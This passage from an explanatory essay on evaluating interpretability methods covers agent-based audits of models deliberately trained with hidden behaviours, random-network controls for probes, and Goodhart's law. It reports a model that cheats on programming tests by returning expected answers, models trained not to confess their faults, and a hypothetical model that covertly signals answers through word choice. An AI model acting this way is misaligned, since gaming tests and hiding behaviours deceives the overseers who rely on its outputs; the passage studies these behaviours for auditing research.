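| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Raw text completion, where the model continues a text outside the usual chat format, hardly helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself, and the agent never used it in two thirds of those runs. Steering towards honesty made things worse because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

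Tools for examining a model's internals gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The agent found one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the tools with a helper model raised it to 15. A researcher who had compared the autoencoder only with chat would have seen a large improvement without learning that other tools did better.

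Even a relevant clue doesn't always help the investigating agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can do well when researchers check its output directly but still not help the agent. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is already well behind the best models of late 2026.

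The scoring is generous, since the agent loses no points for nine false accusations if the tenth is right. That may be acceptable for producing leads, but a company deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know how often a lead is false. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow, deliberate training, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

### Explanations of random networks

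Running a method on random networks is a control, like giving readers an empty explanation, and Méloux and colleagues turn it into a statistical test. They apply a method to the real network and to B copies with random weights, and count how many copies score at least as well as the original:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reads a property off the real network with 80 per cent accuracy, and does at least as well on 3 of 100 random copies. Then p is 4 / 101, or about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies can be enough, because if the probe does worse on all of them, p is 1 / 21, or about 0.048.

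They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer could tell positive from negative reviews much better than guessing, which by the usual standard means that BERT represents sentiment throughout. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes can do well even on a random network because it still passes on some information about which words went in, and words like "terrible" reveal a lot about a review.

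BERT may still compute something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a harder task might have revealed more. In a second test, on parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

A third test revisited evidence that language models contain a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so they add to the map, but much less than they appear to when compared with guessing.

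The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all. In the third test, the researchers kept the original word representations and randomised only the layers, to see what the layers had added. For a claim about one layer, they suggest randomising only that layer.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. It applies to any proxy task, because a proxy never matches its end-task exactly, and optimising the proxy also rewards changes that help only with the proxy.

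Picking the method that scores highest on a quick quiz is enough to make its score tend to overstate its usefulness. Suppose each score is the sum of the method's real usefulness and the effect of some quirk of the quiz, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Methods that score 4 points above average are then, on average, only 2 points above average in usefulness. The more methods a team tries, the higher the winning score tends to be, and the more it tends to overstate the winner's usefulness.

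If developers reward a language model for writing explanations that let readers predict another model's answers, it could learn to signal each answer through its wording, for instance by using "clearly" only when the answer is yes. Readers would soon predict 98 per cent of the answers correctly without learning anything about how the other model works. Testing them on new cases without the explanations would reveal this.

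Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a medical system that optimises treatment to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will take the pills. Lee and colleagues point to tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Models that saw only one of the two sentences, and so could not compare them, still learned to answer correctly because the people who wrote the test had left clues in the wording.

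Méloux and colleagues also want explanations to be useful, but they warn that a benchmark of usefulness without a random control can give a high score to an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. This is a serious objection to choosing research projects by proxy task, as Google DeepMind's team now does. Richard Ngo has a related worry that practical work could drift into collecting evidence to persuade company leaders, since persuading them can be much easier than making models safer.

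But measures that don't involve tasks have the same problem. Explained variance is also a proxy, and designers of sparse autoencoders spent years improving it before anyone had shown that it tracked usefulness. When a proxy close to the end task fails, someone is more likely to notice. Subhash and Josh would like autoencoders to be trained directly for good performance on practical tasks, even if their reconstructions get slightly worse. That might help, but researchers would then have to test them on tasks not used in training.

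Most of the available remedies make it harder for researchers to tailor their work to the measure. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five of their dimensions and the cases where a method failed, not just the flattering figures. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to declare which task they chose, so that readers can see whether it favoured a particular explanation. The highest tier of Sanchez and Yu's framework requires a new experiment in the world, whose result nobody can tune in advance.

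The most direct remedy is to keep testing explanations on the end-task. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with quick automated checks on 12 of the models, but they discovered the tool-to-agent gap only because they also ran full audits. The insurer could likewise use an automated score to screen 50 kinds of explanation, then have staff try the top three and a few low-scoring ones on real claims. If the low-scoring ones help just as much, the insurer needs a new score.
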